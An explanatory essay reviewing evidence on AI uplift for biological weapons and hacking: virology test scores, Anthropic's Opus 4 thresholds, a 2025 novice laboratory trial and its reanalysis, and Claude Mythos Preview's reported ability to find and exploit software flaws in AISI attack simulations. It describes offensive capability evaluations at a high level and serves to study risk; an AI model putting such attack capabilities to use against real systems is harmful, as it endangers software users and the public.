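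The virology test contributed little to the decision on Opus 4 because it could not separate the models that needed new safeguards from those that did not. Anthropic's threshold was the experts' average score of 22.1%. Opus 4 passed it, but so did Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ordinary safeguards. Anthropic called the test saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best published score was 43.8% and it was implausible that half of such carefully reviewed questions had wrong answers. They were right that the test could still tell models apart, but Anthropic could no longer use it to rule out the need for new safeguards, because its new models no longer failed it.

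### Epoch AI's objections to the scoring

Ho and Berg supported the decision but could not check much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme for the planning trial, so outsiders could not tell what a plan scoring 25% or 63% contained. It also had not explained how it chose 2.8 and five as the two thresholds. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing a full marking scheme might help an attacker, but saw no such danger in stating the range of possible scores.

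The range matters because the upper line may have been impossible to reach. Five times the internet-only score of 25% is 125%. If plans could score no more than 100%, the largest possible improvement was four times. Anthropic also gave an alternative version of the upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed that this meant the gain divided by the score with the model:

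raw uplift = (score with model − score without model) / score with model

By that definition, a fivefold improvement is (5 − 1) / 5, or 0.8, so the two versions are the same. With an internet-only score of 25%, even a perfect plan would reach only 0.75.

This problem does not undermine the ASL-3 decision, which rested on how close Opus 4 came to the lower threshold. It does matter for anyone who reads 2.53 as about halfway to the dangerous level of five. If scores were capped at 100%, the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was not clearly safe, but no result compared with that internet-only group could have met Anthropic's standard for dangerous.

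Ho and Berg also argued that developers in general have a reason to test lightly or report little, because finding a dangerous ability may mean having to delay or restrict their own product. They therefore put more trust in outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and SecureBio. They had so much to criticise partly because Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors, as they noted. Its report on Opus 4 included ten biological evaluations, against four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini.

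In September 2025, Anthropic returned to the sceptics' case in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* It agreed that quiz scores were not enough and that its planning trial was an imperfect proxy for a real attack, and it said its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It argued for acting because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits were already removing material barriers. The planning trial made it plausible that a model could help a non-expert more than the internet does, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory study to find out whether it would.

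### Virology scores in 2026

Models have since outscored every expert who took the test. SecureBio found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reported a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next model. The highest scores come from Anthropic's own testing, published in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the later one for Claude Mythos 5.1.

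| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | SecureBio | 22.1% |
| o3 | SecureBio | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 56%, or 59% with the updated set-up |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 59%, or 55% with the updated set-up |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 58% with the updated set-up |

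Small differences between scores in this table mean little. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 switched order when Anthropic updated its set-up to suit newer models, and the company did not consider the differences meaningful. Some developers also run only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the questions without images, for which it gives an expert average of 21.1%.

Anthropic's formal judgement has barely changed. In its 2026 system cards, it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the novice threshold, much as it had about Opus 4. It treats its recent models as having the ability, which it calls a conservative choice. For the virology test, it still uses the experts' 22.1% as its mark, which a model passes whether it scores 25% or 58%. Anthropic also has less reason to settle the question. It explained in the Opus 5 system card that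 exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place.

OpenAI, too, treats its models as if they had the ability. Its *GPT-5.6 August update* classifies the new versions of two models as High in biology and chemistry, the level OpenAI had already given ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In its *GPT-5.6* report, OpenAI accepts the sceptics' premise that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, but uses it as a reason to put safeguards at several points along the chain. It also reserves its most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users, much as Hendrycks had proposed. Anthropic went further and launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. By then, its stated concerns included state weapons programmes as well as novices.

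More of the debate now concerns people who already have expertise. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's refusals probably reduced how much it could help novices, but that the model might still help experienced attackers plan. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though they still had to supply judgement that the model lacked. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepted Anthropic's conclusion that this model could not replace rare weapons specialists. But it objected that the conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom addressed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

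Higher scores give a sceptic little reason to change position. If the obstacle is growing and testing a virus, a model that outscores every virologist on a written test is hardly more alarming than one that outscores 94% of them. SecureBio has itself become more explicit about this limit. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, it called the link between test scores and potential harm "poorly understood" and ranked laboratory trials above written tests as evidence. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful abilities.

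SecureBio still defends written tests on practical grounds. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs far less. A large laboratory trial costs millions, and its results may be out of date within months. SecureBio proposes using a few good trials to learn which written tests predict success in the laboratory, then relying on those tests for each new model. By its count, only one trial so far has been large enough to begin this work.

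## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

The trial SecureBio had in mind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt the basic techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

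Some readers concluded that written advice cannot replace laboratory skill, and others that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. The paper also contains evidence that the models helped a little, so people can cite it for both "no effect" and "modest benefit".

### How the trial worked

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no training in laboratory techniques. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The organisers blocked email, messaging and posting on forums so that participants could not ask experts for help.

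The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, which had scored highest in SecureBio's original virology comparison. The developers' safety classifiers were off for the trial.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the workflow: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

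| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The work was easier than a real attempt would be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

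### "No effect" and "modest benefit"

The main result depends on nine successes, four among the 77 people with models and five among the 76 without. One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have put the group with models ahead. A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, gave a P-value of 0.759.

These results show no sign of a benefit, but the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because success was so rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Those increases would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% and 17%, respectively.

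The evidence for a modest benefit comes from the rest of the data, especially cell culture. There, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and the P-value of 0.059 just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a P-value of 0.025. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Excluding people who dropped out can bias a comparison, although almost equal numbers left each group. A more serious problem is that cell culture was one of several secondary measures, so the result raises the same multiple-comparisons concern as OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

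The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the group with models for every step except the last one in DNA assembly. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They assumed that the effects of AI access on the tasks were similar but not identical, so each task's estimate drew partly on the others. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value is in that range. The probability that access helped at all was 85.5%.

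The same model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 9%. This is a reasonable best guess, but the researchers chose the method after the trial. The estimate also relies more on the easier tasks, because so few people completed the others.

Steph Batalis of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises readers of AI safety evaluations to ask what the researchers measured and which claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). "No effect" is accurate only if it means no statistically significant effect on the main measure. "Modest benefit" is the most likely interpretation of all five tasks together, but the interval also includes no benefit and some harm.

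The trial provides better evidence against a large effect, but the size of effect it rules out depends on whether one counts in multiples or in percentage points. In multiples, the pooled interval makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for a typical task. It does not exclude the increase the researchers had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4% (a factor of 2.15). In percentage points, the raw counts for the core tasks give a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better, which easily excludes the planned gain of nearly 22 points. So one reader can say that the models might have doubled novices' chances, while another can say that they helped at most a few people in every hundred.

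The upper limit of 2.62 is also slightly below the 2.8-fold improvement that Anthropic had set as its lower threshold for Opus 4. This is not reassuring, because Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while this trial counted people who completed physical tasks.

Small gains on single tasks could also combine into a larger one. As Active Site points out, the chance of completing the whole sequence is the product of the chances of completing each part. If a model raised the chance of success on each of the three core tasks by a fifth, regardless of the results on the other two, the chance of completing all three would rise by 73% (1.2³ = 1.73), from 6.6% to about 11%. In a group of 77, that is about four extra people, a difference that a trial of this size would probably miss.

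### Hand skills and expert judgement

The dispute over why the models did not help more is mainly about tacit knowledge. If the novices failed because they lacked it, better models may change little, but if they failed because the models gave poor advice, the result may already be out of date.

Participants' opinions offer some support for the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think them less useful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

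Other results count against the idea that hand skills were the main obstacle. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and the visual signs of healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. The success rate was much lower for DNA assembly, which partly involved choosing the right materials by analysing DNA sequences. The models often got this wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but their requests were correct about as often.

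Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which counts a little against this explanation. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

SecureBio's scientists argued in October 2026 that the field relies too much on inexperience as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier, because some of it is much easier to acquire than the rest. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common failures would take weeks to months. Learning to adapt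 a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that no manual describes, could take years.

Jia and colleagues point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still in high school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. Their conclusion therefore depends on the further premise that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Outsiders can hardly check this premise, because defending it publicly in detail would help an attacker.

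The critics they cite include S. B. Ouagrham-Gormley, whose 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* is about the difficulties of expertise and organisation in weapons development. A critic can agree that students learn basic techniques quickly and still expect most attackers to fail. Students have teachers, reliable equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes, and an attacker working in secret would lack much of this. Some know-how also exists only in the way a group works together, and even someone with good manual skills may not be able to tell why an experiment has failed. In the trial, more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with a ready-equipped laboratory and simplified work.

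This low success rate does not show which side is right. The SecureBio scientists could also expect most people to fail within eight weeks, because they estimate that some of the relevant skills take months to learn. A longer trial would be more informative, because the success rate should keep rising with practice if basic skills are enough, but level off if expert judgement is the barrier.

Expert judgement is the kind of tacit knowledge that written advice is most likely to convey. Brent and McKelvey had made the related argument that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge. A novice could in principle acquire hand skills by practising and get judgement from a model. In the trial, however, the model's advice on matters of judgement was often wrong.

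### The reanalysis of the DNA task

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to look for these errors in participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. Someone with the sequences can make these choices entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been especially useful.

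| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Whole group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Originally coded as requesting the correct ones | 56 |
| Used the correct pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

When Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people actually used in their last attempt, they found that only 29 had a workable approach. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original coding gave a rate of 21%, because it counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. On that count, it looked as though most people had a workable plan and then failed at the bench, as the tacit-knowledge explanation would predict. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones.

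The reanalysis presents 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate, and the true rate is probably lower. People who chose the right pieces and method may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the figure, because the 29 would exclude anyone who failed with a correct plan through poor technique and then switched to a wrong one. If none of the other 31 people would have succeeded with a correct plan, the rate among all 60 would be 20%.

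Even the high figure is consistent with both explanations. Seventeen people had a workable approach and still failed, so hands-on work was an obstacle. But if all 60 had received a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have produced the correct DNA, or 32% of the whole group with models, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. Better advice might therefore have produced a clear benefit on this task. On the original, looser coding, the internet-only group requested correct materials about as often as the group with models, so the recount does not show that the models made people worse at choosing.

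Rodriguez and colleagues also used the transcripts to compare newer models with those in the trial. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better, which is important because a novice may not know what information to provide. The researchers suggest that uplift could be greater in a future trial.

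That seems likely for this task, but correcting known mistakes does not make a model reliable on new ones. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can design complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required developing a full procedure. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 procedure tasks. Its failed answers typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistake. Ten attempts are therefore much more useful to an expert, who can recognise a good plan, than to novices like those in the trial.

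### Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study

A second study, published in February 2026, the same month as the trial's paper, had a very different main result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. "In silico" means that participants did everything on a computer, and "dual-use" means that the knowledge has both peaceful and harmful applications.

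Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 novices and gave them questions from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to AI models could use several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people without models and 22.2% for experts. They also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

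Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times as high. The figure of 4.16 is larger because it is an odds ratio, and when the chance of success rises, the odds rise by a larger factor.

The wider dispute is over what this gain means. Scale AI presented the study as evidence that a model can, in some cases, let a novice approximate years of biology study within hours. The researchers wrote that models may be reducing the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge, historically one of the main barriers to biological weapons. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with AI help, replied that 17% is still a low score, that nobody entered a laboratory, and that most of the questions were too harmless to reveal much about weapons.

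Low scores are a weak objection to the virology test results, because strict marking kept the experts' scores low too. The absence of laboratory work is a much better reason for doubt, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call it an urgent open question whether these gains transfer to a real laboratory. Also, only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the six sets of short questions. Each person alternated between working with and without models, which allows for differences in ability, but a group of ten may not be typical of novices in general.

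The blog post is also right to question the researchers' conclusion about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues emphasised that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That is unsurprising if most questions gave a model no reason to refuse. The exception was a long virology task. When the researchers gave it directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts.

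Novices gained nothing from models on that long task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. It was the closest task in the study to planning a whole laboratory project, but two problems with the setup weaken the result as evidence for the sceptics. The organisers had given every participant the most important scientific paper in advance, which reduced the need for a model, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

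The two studies are compatible. Both gave novices mid-2025 models, but one marked their answers and the other tested what they had made. In the computer-based study, participants could do well by copying a good answer, and they often did worse than the models did alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, participants with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. In the laboratory, participants had to get a usable answer from a model, recognise whether it was right, and carry it out by hand.

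### Righetti's lessons from the trial

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had earlier criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview for revealing too little about novices in a laboratory. By the time of the trial he worked at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and METR published his reflections on the project. He considers the result informative partly because it surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also established how novices perform without AI, which experts had disputed. If a later trial found that models raised success by 15 percentage points, researchers could judge the increase against that baseline.

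He does not think one trial can show that AI poses little biological risk. The trial covered one threat model, a novice attempting standard laboratory work. Testing whether models help experts design new weapons would be harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. Trials may also underestimate what people could achieve outside them. Participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and other developers can spend months building tools that make it more useful.

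Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was under way, and companies typically deploy a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. Righetti suggests running perhaps two laboratory trials a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every new model. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. A developer that controls access to its model can strengthen the safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

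He had expected others to assume that money was a bigger obstacle than it was. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, the set of written biology tests that includes ProtocolQA. People who could organise such a project were scarcer than money, and this one had occupied a team of four for more than a year.

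Righetti also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Good classifiers take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce how often the classifiers mistakenly block legitimate scientific questions. A company that waited for a trial to find a dangerous effect might have to delay its next model or release it with poorly tested safeguards.

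## Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results

Researchers can test hacking more directly than biology, because a model can attempt much of a real attack on an ordinary computer and an automatic check can often confirm whether the attack worked. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software first. Some specialists saw the announcement as an emergency, and others saw it as marketing.

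### What Anthropic reported

An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could misuse, and an exploit, a working method of misusing it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's developers do not yet know about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

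The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy discarded trivial reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce exploits overnight and had working ones by morning.

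The largest change from earlier models was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found many flaws but could rarely exploit them. In a test on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts, not separate flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws involved. According to a footnote, the test left out the browser's process sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

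In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. When the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine, the model could take full control by combining up to four flaws.

Outsiders could check little of this. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic kept their details secret. For some of them, it published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents. These would let Anthropic prove later that it had the documents in April, but they do not show what the documents contain.

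Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the restricted release. Twelve named organisations, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model for defence, along with more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders eventually, as automated testing tools had, because developers could fix flaws before shipping their code. They worried that, until then, attackers might make better use of the models. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs.

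### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. It first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

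Each of those challenges tests one skill in isolation, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview never finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

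AISI had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and performance was still rising at the cap.

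### Warning, hype or overdue repair

Gary Marcus had found OpenAI's 2024 biology study more worrying than OpenAI did, but he thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was excessive. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the Firefox test ran without sandboxing, that openly downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than recent models. He felt that "we were played", though he agreed that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical preparation.

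In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was not new. GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of known flaws in 2024, and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. He advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent verified them.

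The security researcher Bruce Schneier thought the problem was serious even if the model was not a breakthrough. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, he and David Lie called the problem "far greater than one company and one model" and said the size of the advance was unclear. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had published only the model's successes, not its false-alarm rate. Anthropic did report that contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but this does not give the false-alarm rate because Anthropic had filtered the reports first. Schneier and Lie also objected to a private company deciding alone which critical systems to defend first.

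Eleven days later, Schneier and Barath Raghavan called Mythos Preview "a real but incremental step" in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They warned that people tend to overlook large changes that arrive in small steps. Even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, models from five years ago could not have.

David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, posted that a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf". In *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*, Tangermann quotes his warning that the company would have a serious credibility problem if the threats did not materialise. This standard is hard to apply fairly, because a few quiet months might mean either that the danger was never real or that Anthropic had kept the model from attackers while defenders fixed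 their software. But if Anthropic could cite both attacks and their absence as support for its claims, nobody could show that it was wrong. A better test would be what happens once attackers have a similarly capable model without effective safeguards.

Other specialists thought Mythos Preview had exposed an old failure. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* likened the model to an audit and pointed out that it had not created the bugs it found. In an analysis quoted in Paranj's *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that the world had a "software quality problem" more than a cybersecurity problem. CISA had used nearly the same words before Mythos Preview existed. On this view, the remedy is for companies to write safer code in the first place.

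David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was less impressed. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that organisations already had many known flaws they did not fix, so finding more would not change anything. He is right that finding flaws was not the main bottleneck for many organisations. But unfixed flaws are less dangerous when turning them into attacks takes scarce skill, and Anthropic's most striking figures were about turning flaws into attacks. Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a university in St. Louis, told Quiroz-Gutierrez he feared attackers would no longer need to understand code at all.

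These commentators were arguing about three separate questions: how large the jump was, whether tests without defenders predict real attacks, and whether restricting one model helps when others will follow. Schneier, for example, could think the jump was modest and still expect years of trouble for systems that are hard to repair.

### How large the jump was

The size of the jump depends heavily on the test. Newport's benchmark figures and Anthropic's Firefox figures compare the same two models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later added results from two harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

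| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Newport's benchmark | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| AISI's 32-step network, average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws, full exploits | 0 | 21 |

The 16.5-point gain Newport cites looks small partly because Opus 4.6 already scored 66.6%, so no model could have gained more than 33.4 points. The other tests used a harder task, which Opus 4.6 almost always failed. A full exploit requires a sequence of steps, and a moderate improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. An "incremental" improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce "a leap" in what someone can do with it.

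ExploitBench partly answers Marcus's objection about sandboxing. It uses flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview achieved full exploits on 21 of the 41 flaws, which in a browser would be like taking control of a tab. No other model achieved a full exploit with the standard set-up, though one achieved two with a proprietary set-up. An attacker would still have to get from the tab to the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had helped to do this in real browsers with all defences enabled, but the flaws were still unfixed, so outsiders could not check the claim.

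Much of the evidence that older models were nearly as good at finding flaws came from a single experiment. AISLE, a security company, tested eight small open models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found the one in FreeBSD. Newport cited this result and, separately, the chief executive of Hugging Face, an AI company. A reader commented on Newport's post that the executive had only been quoting AISLE's work. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that it had shown the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, so their results were an upper limit on what they would find in a fully automatic search. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code that has already been picked out is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. The experiment therefore shows that small models can do part of the task, but not whether they could have done all of it.

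The most thorough attempt to settle the matter is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on June 11, 2026. Epoch AI assessed Mythos's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to write exploits, and reached a different verdict on each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, which Epoch AI called a clear and large improvement. Much of the gain came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on ExploitGym and ExploitBench itself, though ExploitBench's makers verified the results and transcripts from their benchmark. AISI's figures are the most independent evidence, and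 they also favour Mythos Preview over earlier models.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because no suitable unsaturated benchmark existed. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations had more than tripled by May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new type of flaw.

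The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This result is good evidence about curl, but it also reflects how few flaws were left to find after the earlier tools had been used.

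Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in searching for flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare also remarked on how few false alarms it raised. The model can try to exploit a suspected flaw, so it can often confirm that the flaw is real before a person looks at it, which could save a great deal of work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, AI bug reports were known as "slop" that cost almost nothing to produce and took maintainers a long time to check.

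Anthropic had good grounds for its claim about exploits, but Newport and Marcus could reasonably doubt that AI's ability to find flaws had changed as much. Anthropic itself had said that publicly available models were still "extremely competent" at finding them.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. AISI then found that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that Anthropic had expected a lead of six to 18 months. Sceptics could argue that a model of about the same ability was publicly available and no catastrophe had followed.

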